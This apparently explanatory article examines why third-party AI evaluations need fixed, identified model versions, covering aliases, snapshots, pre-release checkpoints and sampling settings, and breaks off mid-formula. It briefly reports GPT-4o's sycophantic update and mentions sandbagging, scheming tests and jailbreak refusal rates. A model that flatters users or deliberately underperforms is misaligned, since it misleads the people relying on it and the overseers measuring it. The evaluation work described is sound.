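# Fixed model versions for reproducible third-party evaluation of AI systems

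## Why an evaluation needs a fixed and identified version

An evaluation of an AI system is a structured test in which evaluators give the system questions or tasks, score its answers and report a result, such as an accuracy, a refusal rate or a list of attacks that got past its safeguards. Developers evaluate their own models. People and organizations outside the developer, such as academic groups, nonprofits and government institutes, also evaluate them and are called third-party evaluators. Most people who use the results did not run the test. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, reads a finding about a named model and applies it to the version now offered under that name, which may differ from the one tested.

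With ordinary software that step is mostly safe, because a published release is a file and anyone can check that their copy matches the one in the report. With many of the most capable AI models, however, the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output) on computers it controls, and outsiders send requests through an application programming interface (API) or a chat product. The developer can change what runs behind the interface without changing the name, often for good reasons such as repairing a fault or blocking a new kind of attack. An outsider may then have no way of knowing which system an earlier evaluation tested.

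### How a hosted model answers a request

An API request carries a question, the name of a model and perhaps some settings. Before the question reaches the model, the provider's software may prefix it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user often cannot read. The software may also screen the request for misuse and add material from a web search or another tool. A router then passes everything to one of many servers.

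The model's weights turn the text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature zero the software should always take the most probable one. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company, which develops the Claude models, also excludes the least likely tokens, keeping only the most probable ones whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Its models are too big for one chip, so it spreads each across tens of chips or more, and it runs them on three makes of hardware. A final filter may check the finished answer. The whole arrangement, from the weights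 and prompts to the software and chips, is called the serving configuration.

Changes in the other layers are easier to overlook than new weights, and none of the three faults in Anthropic's postmortem involved new weights. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A server misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, could exclude the most probable token from consideration.

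Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later episode, from March and April 2026, in a product built around the model. The company lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming assistant, Claude Code, from high to medium. A bug then repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Finally, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep replies shorter, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The model names did not change, and the API was unaffected. Two evaluators who tested "Opus 4.6" in the same week, one through the API and one through Claude Code, could therefore have been testing materially different systems. In both episodes, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, even though it could inspect its own servers.

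*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two problems. The "versioning problem" is that earlier outputs may not be informative about a system that still has the same label. The "credit assignment problem" arises even if nothing changes, because an outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell whether the model, the hidden prompt or a filter produced the behaviour.

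### When a name identifies a system

Computer security has long had ways to identify exactly which software a report describes. A public record of a software flaw lists the affected versions. An audit of a device's built-in software cites a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file changes. These identifiers let a later reader check whether they have the same software, though they don't make it safer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that AI evaluators also rely on names, but without the identification methods that made names reliable in computer security.

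In their account, an identifier such as a model name *resolves* to a serving configuration when someone uses it. It is *stable* over a context if it resolves to the same configuration every time within that context, which can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or some mixture. A claim about the system is *bound* if the identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and still resolves to a configuration. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. It may be true of the configuration the evaluators tested, but a later party cannot reliably get back to that configuration.

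In symbols, let I be the set of identifiers, S the set of possible configurations, and ⊥ the outcome in which an identifier leads to nothing. Resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

and r(i; c) is what identifier i resolves to on a particular occasion c. Then, for a context C,

stable(r, i, C) holds if there is one s in S ∪ {⊥} such that r(i; c) = s for every c in C;

a claim about i, for use in C, is bound if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥.

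The last condition rules out names that the provider has withdrawn. Such a name is formally stable because it returns an error to everyone, every time. The context must also include the evaluation itself. If a name switched to a different configuration on Friday and has not changed since, it is stable over the following weeks, but a claim about the model tested on Thursday can no longer be checked using that name.

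Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when the same identifier leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. Presumably, replacing the weights is a material change and swapping a broken chip for an identical one is not. Whether a system prompt edit that moves one benchmark by 3% is material depends on the claim being evaluated. Their measurements of changing backend identifiers don't show whether a change is material, since an identifier can change without affecting the answers. An evaluator therefore has to say which differences would undermine the finding.

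Every safety claim about an AI system asserts both that a tested configuration had some property and that people who request the system by name now reach that configuration. Better benchmarks, larger samples and more careful scoring help support only the first assertion.

### Three uses that fail without stability

Ristea and Mavroudis examine three uses of evaluation results, starting with replication. Suppose a research group reports that a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests, and another group sends the same requests to the same model name and gets 60%. If the name always refers to the same version, either the original finding was wrong or the groups measured differently, and they can find out which by exchanging prompts, settings and scoring code. If the name can refer to different versions, the provider may also have changed the system between the two tests. Comparing methods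 then can't settle the question, because rerunning the original method tests only the current system. Even if the groups find a real difference between their procedures, they may be unable to show that it explains the gap.

In Sarkar's (2026) study, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, a large DeepSeek variant failed on all 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected the time limit in the study's own software, but the host had already retired the model, so nobody could check. Sarkar withdrew the claim that the model was inaccessible and recorded the cause as unresolved.

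The same ambiguity appears in a larger attempt to repeat published work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and had published research materials. Thirteen were excluded because their materials were not complete enough to run. Of the remaining five, none reproduced fully and only two seemed partly reproducible. These results are at most weak evidence that the models had changed, because most of the failures came from missing code and data, and for the rest the design cannot separate a changed model from chance or from gaps in the original materials. The paper also points out that OpenAI promises stability for a dated version, and that no one had yet shown how far the promise holds in practice.

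An auditor tests a model, often before its release, and certifies that it meets some standard. Months later, a regulator wants to know whether the deployed system is the certified one. With a stable identifier, the regulator can check, and a mismatch triggers a new audit. Without one, the certificate can stop applying to the deployed system without anyone noticing. The regulator must then either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat the system as possibly uncertified every time it is used. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the European Union's AI Act assumes an audit stays informative until the provider declares a change. They cite xAI's model Grok, which could generate sexualised images of minors, according to reports in late December 2025. The European Commission opened proceedings, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images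 and which version the company deployed as the remedy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of such changing systems as an unsolved technical problem.

The remaining use is applying a result from one host to another. Several companies may offer a model whose weights are public, and some of them compress the weights to save money. Developers also sell their closed models through partners, as OpenAI does through Microsoft's Azure. A customer of one host who relies on a test run at another assumes that both serve the same model in the same way. Anthropic's routing error shows how much hosts can differ while offering a model under the same name. Misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% in the worst hour, but at only 0.18% on Amazon's service, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The stray Thai and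 Chinese characters appeared only on Anthropic's own API. If an evaluator had tested through Google's cloud at the end of August 2025, the result would have been sound for Google's customers but doubtful for Anthropic's.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that one model name can cover different behaviour. Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A snapshot is one released set of weights with its own identifier, which the provider says will not change. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four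 because the June snapshot skipped the reasoning and answered "No".

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the data did not support this. The 500 numbers in the original test were all prime, so accuracy measured only how often a model answered "prime". When they tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, the results reversed. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Either habit scores about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. In most cases, none of the four snapshots actually checked for divisors.

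Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that capability and behaviour differ. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is expensive, and developers do not repeat it for routine updates. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs far less and happens regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. The coding result had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the June snapshot had begun wrapping its code in formatting marks, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the code inside was correct.

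The critics were right about capability, but that should not reassure evaluators much, because much safety evaluation measures behaviour, such as whether the system refuses a request and whether it can be persuaded to comply. On 100 sensitive questions wrapped in a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), GPT-4 gave direct answers 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. A March figure published as a fact about "GPT-4" was therefore out of date by the summer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observed that drifting behaviour breaks products and makes research through these APIs hard to reproduce.

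The dispute could be settled because both snapshots were still available under their own identifiers, so the critics could put new questions to the same systems that Chen and colleagues had tested. With only the name "GPT-4" to query, they could have objected to the choice of numbers but not shown what it concealed. The study compared two dated snapshots, so it does not show whether a snapshot changes under its own identifier, a limit that later citations tend to blur.

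A newer example, which does not depend on a flawed test set, comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, conversations with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 8.6 percentage points, and conversations with the March 2025 version shifted it by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points. According to the researchers, the two versions were equal in scale and differed only in post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. Their fitted curve predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with a hundred times the computing power of the frontier models of the day.

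### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o also provides the clearest case of a model changing within days while people were using it. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's pre-launch tests had looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

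Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had covered at least three configurations: the old version, the new version, and the new version with an altered prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people asking the same question at the same moment could reach different configurations. A small share of users had already used the new version in a trial before launch. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made similar updates before, and counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT over about a year.

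If an outside group had measured sycophancy in ChatGPT on 20 April and found little, the finding would have stayed true of the version the group tested after the update. But it would have been useless to a person using ChatGPT on 26 April, who could not tell which version was answering. The rollback presumably made the finding relevant again, though only OpenAI could know. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning, which is too strong by their own definitions.

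### Same version, same output, same conclusion

People who ask for a "reproducible" evaluation may want any of three things, and fixing the version secures only one of them.

Fixing the version means that a later request reaches the same configuration, but the same question may still get a different answer because the software draws tokens at random. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that setting the temperature to zero rarely guarantees identical outputs, even for open models that researchers run themselves with identical settings. Identical answers also do not prove that the version is the same. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the March and June snapshots gave the same output on more than 90% of a set of visual puzzles, but their answers about primes differed greatly. La Malfa,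 Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, considered storing hashes of a model's answers and comparing them over time, but rejected the method as unsound for both reasons.

Reaching the same conclusion is usually what matters, and a repeat evaluation can fail to do so even when no model version has changed. Sarkar asked eight models to extract the structure of written prompts, several times each, and ranked them by how well their repeated answers agreed. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the bottom model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top model kept its place in only 68%. Switching between two equally defensible rules for combining repeated measurements changed four of the eight rows in the table. Pinning every model to an exact snapshot would not have made the conclusion about the best model more reliable.

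Conclusions can also hold across model versions, and some should be required to. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose definitions Angermeir and colleagues adopt, uses "reproducibility" to mean that a different team gets the same result with the same measuring system, and "replicability" to mean that a different team gets it with a different system. A broad claim about language models should be tested for replicability on several models. A claim that one named system refuses certain requests should first be tested for reproducibility, but an unannounced update makes that test impossible. Angermeir and colleagues found that their reruns fit neither definition, partly because the models might have changed.

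Some findings don't need a fixed version. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models without reservation for existence proofs, where a single instance is enough, and for producing candidate solutions that others can check independently. For example, if an evaluator records a working exploit that a hosted model wrote for a known flaw, anyone can still run the exploit after the model is updated.

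## Choosing which version to evaluate

An evaluator who wants a fixed version must first decide which one. A name such as "GPT-5" can refer to a model still in development, a dated release available through the API, or the chatbot in a phone app. Some developers also publish downloadable weights. Evaluators may learn very little about one of these from a careful, repeatable test of another.

### Four candidates and the questions they answer

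A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during development. Outsiders who test one before release can find a dangerous capability while the developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards. The developer may also lend them a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that if testers have only the commercial model, limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result, and safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. For example, a commercial model that fails to plan a cyberattack may be refusing to do it even though it is able to.

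Safeguards can also change how two models compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about as capable with them. The first result applies to someone who finds a way around the safeguards, and the second to an ordinary customer.

A public snapshot is a good choice when other people should be able to check claims about a named version. Anyone with an account can send the same prompts to the same model identifier for as long as the provider offers it. Evaluators can also usually write their own system prompt, which removes one source of hidden variation.

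The consumer chatbot is the right version to test when the claim is about what people encounter. Michaelov and colleagues recommend currently deployed systems for research on how AI affects individuals and society, provided that researchers justify the choice. The API may not offer everything the chatbot does. When OpenAI released GPT-5, programmers could call gpt-5-thinking and two smaller variants directly, but ChatGPT also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which gives the thinking model extra computation in parallel. A study of "GPT-5" through the API could have missed the setting that some ChatGPT users relied on most. However, testing the chatbot gives researchers less control, because it may adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two testers with different histories can get different behaviour from the same product.

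An evaluator who downloads a model's weights can run the same version again later or examine its internals. The results describe those weights as run on the evaluator's own computers, and may not apply to a company's hosted version.

### What a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues give the most systematic account of when a researcher needs open weights. They define a closed model as one that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full description of its architecture, and code that returns the probability of every possible next token. They ask which kind is sufficient for each scientific aim.

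| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model's behaviour | Only with a fixed version | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only with fixed versions and a way to separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explaining a model from its outputs | Only with both of these and more information than the text alone | Yes |
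| Studying internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; some questions also need the training data or code |

To explain why one hosted system outperforms another, a researcher needs to know which component caused the difference, as well as having fixed versions. This is the credit assignment problem. A system that solves more arithmetic problems may contain a better language model, or it may be passing the sums to a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues still allow researchers to compare two closed systems as complete commercial products, provided the versions are fixed and the researchers don't claim to know why one did better. Such a comparison is often enough for a buyer or regulator.

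The extra information in the fifth row is mostly probabilities. For example, a researcher might test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world using a story in which a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. The researcher compares the probability the model gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, with the probability it gives to "water", which would not. A closed model returns only the word it generated. Asking it which word is more plausible instead measures how well it answers questions about sentences, and earlier work suggests that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models have an advantage at this. Some APIs return probabilities for the text they generate, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that returns them for words the researcher chooses.

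The "no" for internal mechanisms applies to public access to closed models. A developer can give selected outsiders deeper access, including to the model's internal activity, and Charnock and colleagues describe several ways to do this without sharing the weights.

Michaelov and colleagues also say that to solve the versioning problem, a provider would have to let users specify the exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and give assurances that both promises can be trusted. To their knowledge, no provider does all of this.

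The first part is fairly common. Michaelov and colleagues themselves list three dated versions of GPT-4o that were available when they wrote. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned or dated identifiers, and five documented an identifier that users could pin, which means requesting one exact snapshot instead of a name that may later point to a newer one. None published enough for an outsider to trace an answer from the API back to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. Only one person did the scoring, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the pair searched for counterexamples to every score of zero across the sample. The assurance therefore seems to be missing, at least for these nine companies in 2026.

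Persistence is harder to judge, since a "reasonable period" depends on the study. A promise of one year's availability covers a six-week evaluation, but not a replication three years later. Both GPT-3.5 snapshots from the 2023 study of prime numbers are already unavailable.

So the claim that no provider offers everything required still holds, mainly because the assurance is missing. An evaluator willing to take the provider's word can still do sound work on a pinned snapshot if the work ends before the provider retires the snapshot, but an evaluator who is checking up on the provider has less reason to take its word.

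Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and say that a high reported score is not a sufficient reason to choose a closed one. This is good advice for a linguist studying language models in general, but it does not help an evaluator deciding whether a particular company's closed model is safe to release, because no open model can stand in for it. For that evaluator, the table is more useful as a list of what to request from the developer.

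### Why pre-release tests often cover a version nobody can use

Results from pre-release testing can affect a launch only if they arrive before it, so testing starts while the developer is still changing the model. The developer may also train the model further in response to what the testers find, which makes the version they tested outdated.

Before launching GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, OpenAI gave an earlier checkpoint to METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR had the checkpoint for seven days and ran quick experiments using an agent scaffold (the software that lets a model take actions and use tools) that suited an older model, o1. METR estimated that the checkpoint had a 50% chance of completing a task that lasted about 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results,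 and METR's own results seemed in line with them.

The finding is about the checkpoint, though it probably described the released GPT-4.5 fairly well, since OpenAI expected production figures to "vary slightly". An outsider had to rely on OpenAI for that estimate. OpenAI had tested checkpoints throughout training and then ran a final round of automated tests on the launched model. An outside evaluator with seven days on an earlier checkpoint cannot run that final round until the release.

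The problem remains even when evaluators have more time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and that the model was released on 7 August, four weeks after the first checkpoint. An AI model researched this list of timelines and a person spot-checked it, so its dates deserve less confidence than dates from METR itself. The phrase "first checkpoint" implies that there were others, and evaluators working over such a period have to report which checkpoint produced each number.

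The same list has two cases from 2026. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was the sounder choice because, with a new checkpoint after two days and a launch soon after, anything Apollo measured quickly could have become a public verdict on "Opus 4.6".

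The largest documented gap between a tested model and a released model of the same name comes from tests by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. In December 2024 it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the preview's score as 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's tests on the same puzzles, the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

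ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The release was a different model that accepted images as well as text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and did not offer as much computation as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the release directly on the benchmark. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the two sets of results are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

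The settings also differ, because "low" described a budget for the whole test in the preview but an option that any customer could select in the release. At medium effort, the released model answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's. At high effort, the model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Although that is close to the preview's result, the easier puzzles tended to finish first, and ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard. The gap is therefore well supported at low and medium effort but unknown at high effort.

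Newer models have long since made these scores outdated, but the way ARC Prize handled them is still useful. When OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a notice to the original announcement, tested the released model within a week, and published the new scores next to the old ones. A reader who finds the 87.5% score today can also find out that the model that earned it was never available to customers.

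Early checkpoints can still be a good choice, because some safety questions are about how a model developed, and evaluators can't answer those well by testing the released snapshot. OpenAI's account of METR's work on GPT-4.5 includes a warning that outsiders can give only limited assurances from tests of a fully trained model. Testing during development may also be needed, for example to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

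### The highest score across several snapshots

A developer usually has many internal snapshots of a model and must decide which snapshot's score to publish. Anthropic reported results for the final snapshot of Opus 4.8, with safeguards, unless it stated otherwise. It used a wider range of evidence to judge catastrophic risk, drawing on the release candidates and the trends it saw during training.

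A developer can go further and report, for each test, the highest score that any snapshot achieved. If one snapshot could do something dangerous, the others may have the same ability, hidden by weaker prompting or later fine-tuning. Reporting the highest score may overestimate the danger and lead to some unnecessary precautions, but underestimating it could do much more harm.

As a description of the product, the highest score has two defects. The first is statistical. Suppose that *k* snapshots all have the same true score *p*, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected highest result is then

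E[max] = p + c(k) × σ

where c(k) is about 0.85 for three snapshots, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. On a test of 100 questions with a true score of 50%, σ is about 5 percentage points. The best of five equally able snapshots would therefore score nearly 56% on average, and the extra 6 points would be luck.

The second defect appears when a report covers several tests. If one snapshot scores 80% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity, and another scores 65% and 75%, a table of highest scores would show 80% and 75%, a combination that neither snapshot achieved.

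Reporting the highest score is also cautious only when a higher score means more danger. If the test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, the highest score is the most flattering, and a cautious developer would publish the lowest. Even for dangerous capabilities, the highest score can be too low if every attempt to elicit the capability was weak. OpenAI treats its own results for GPT-4.5 as a lower bound, because better prompting, further fine-tuning or longer runs might have revealed more capability.

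Readers can safely use a maximum score if the developer also publishes the score of the released snapshot. The maximum then informs the decision about risk, and the snapshot's score describes what customers received.

### From the claim to the version

It helps to write the claim to be tested as a full sentence before asking for access. "GPT-5 is resistant to jailbreaks" is too vague to test, because "GPT-5" could mean the bare model, the API with its filters, or ChatGPT. A more testable claim is "The version of ChatGPT available to free users in Britain in May refuses these 200 requests," which specifies the system and the month.

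Which version to evaluate usually depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what a model could do for a skilled attacker, the evaluator needs a helpful-only checkpoint or, failing that, a snapshot with as few safeguards as the developer will allow. If the claim is about the safeguards, they must be switched on in the form users will encounter. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluation similarly varies with the claim. For a claim that safeguards withstand attack, OpenAI asks evaluators to report which safeguard configuration they tested, how they attacked it and how much effort they allowed. For a comparison between systems, it asks for the same tasks, tools, scoring and budget.

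Often the right version does not exist yet. An evaluator may have a checkpoint in July but want to draw conclusions about a product that launches in August. The evaluator should then plan two rounds from the start, with the full set of tests on the checkpoint and a selection on the release. The selection should favour tests whose results decided the conclusion, especially if they fell close to a threshold, and tests of behaviour that late training can easily change, such as refusals or persuasiveness. A few tests of basic capability are also worth including, because a large change there suggests that the release is a substantially different model.

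The second round needs the same prompts, scaffold, settings and scoring code as the first, and enough questions to detect a change that would matter. If each round uses 100 independent questions and the scores are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points could easily be mistaken for random variation. With 400 questions per round, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Using identical questions in both rounds usually reduces it further, because some questions are hard for both versions.

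If the two rounds disagree, the evaluator will want to run the checkpoint again to rule out a fault in the test. This requires access to the checkpoint for a while after the launch, which the evaluator should request before starting work. If a second round is impossible, the evaluator should claim only what the first round supports. METR's 30 minutes is then a result about "an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5", and that phrase should appear in both the headline and the methods section.

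## Pinning a version through a public API and planning for its retirement

If the claim is about a version that anyone can request through a public API, an evaluator can usually pin it without the developer's help. The work has five steps:

1. Find the exact snapshot identifier in the provider's documentation.
2. Make sure that it is not an alias, a convenient name that the provider may later point to a different snapshot.
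3. Save the identifier that comes back with every response, along with the date and time.
4. Set every setting that the provider still lets customers control, even where the default looks right.
5. Send all the requests through one host.

A study that does all this still has a deadline, because providers retire snapshots, occasionally within weeks of release. Researchers can plan for this by checking the retirement policy before running the first test.

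### Telling a snapshot from an alias

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat through its API since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found in DeepSeek's release notes that the name had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that its customers' software would continue to work. When it released DeepSeek V2.5, which combined general and coding abilities, it pointed both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to the new model.

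This suits a customer who wants improvements without changing any code. But a study that measured "deepseek-chat" for three months would probably have mixed at least two models. A reader can look up which of the ten releases was behind the name on a given day, but only if the paper gives the date of each request.

A model name's form does not reliably show whether it is an alias. Anthropic used to put a date in its snapshot identifiers, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and also offered a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in 2025 the company typically moved an alias to the newest snapshot within a week of release and recommended the full identifier for production use. Anthropic dropped the date with the Claude 4.6 models in February 2026. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 identifies one fixed snapshot and that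 any updated version gets a new identifier.

So claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is not. Abraham and Bucknall describe the new scheme correctly in one passage but give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in another. Evaluators can check a name with the API function described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, which returns the identifier behind an alias.

Anthropic's promise covers the model's weights and configuration. It doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling software, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. (How to test for such differences is a separate problem.)

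OpenAI's names are less consistent. Many of its older models have both a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and an alias, such as gpt-5, which OpenAI can point to a newer snapshot. On 13 January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, the company pointed the aliases gpt-realtime-mini, for a voice model, and sora-2, for a video model, to snapshots from December 2025. It also listed the identifiers of the previous snapshots for anyone who still needed them.

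The model behind the name chat-latest changes most often. The name points to a model that OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it will regularly update the model behind the name. After introducing chat-latest on 5 May 2026, OpenAI recorded updates on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. The kind of model also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT (until June) to the latest model available to paying subscribers (from August). OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, which could mislead an evaluator who searches the documentation for that word. Evaluators can still use chat-latest to study roughly what ChatGPT users get, provided that they finish between two updates and report the dates.

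OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the API name gpt-6-astra will always refer to the same version. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents a list of snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but the only name in the list is gpt-6-astra. This suggests that the name is fixed, as Anthropic's dateless names are. However, the page does not explain whether OpenAI could later add a dated snapshot and move the plain name to it, as it did with sora-2. An evaluator can reasonably use gpt-6-astra, but should save a copy of the list at the start of the study and compare it with the list at the end.

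Google states that its auto-updated Gemini aliases on Google Cloud always point to the latest stable model. In the Gemini API, it moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May.

Google has begun to redirect model names that looked specific, which is more troublesome for evaluators. It released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Releasebot, a site that republishes companies' announcements, reports in its *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* that since 1 December requests for gemini-2.5-pro have also gone to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from a different product line.

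Redirecting a request keeps a shop's chatbot working when an error would not, but it is worse than an error for an evaluation. The evaluator gets a plausible answer from the wrong model, whereas an error would stop the test and show why. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq, a company that hosts open models, redirects requests as Google does, automatically moving those for older Llama models to newer ones. An evaluator should therefore check for redirections before each batch of tests, because a successful response doesn't show that the old model is still available.

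### What to record and what can still be set

Each response from OpenAI's chat API has a "model" field that names the model used. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the response can also include the service tier, which is the speed and price class OpenAI used to process the request and may differ from the one the customer asked for. Evaluators should save both fields and the complete request with every answer. Because the model field is only the provider's statement, it can reveal that an alias now points to a different version but can't prove which weights produced the answer.

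OpenAI's system_fingerprint field contained a short code for the backend configuration, so a customer could see when OpenAI had changed something that might affect the output. It worked alongside a setting called "seed", with which OpenAI made a best effort to return the same answer to the same request. OpenAI now marks both as deprecated. xAI's *Fingerprint* still describes such a code as part of every response. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to rerun a few tests.

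Most of the controls over randomness are also being removed. For years, evaluators set the temperature to zero to make answers less variable, or adjusted top_p and top_k, which exclude the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed all three settings in version 2026-10-21 of its API, and a request that includes any of them returns an error. Earlier API versions return the error only for Claude 4.7 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview, and only if the value differs from the default. Someone testing Claude Opus 4.6 can therefore still choose a temperature by requesting an older API version, which makes the API version one more thing to pin and record.

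Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperature or top_p values. It also doesn't return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it produced.

The loss is smaller than it may seem, because a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical answers. It did reduce the variation between runs, though, and evaluators must now reduce it by repeating the test. Suppose a test has *n* questions, and the model answers question *i* correctly with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt. The score then varies from one run to the next with standard deviation

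SD = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

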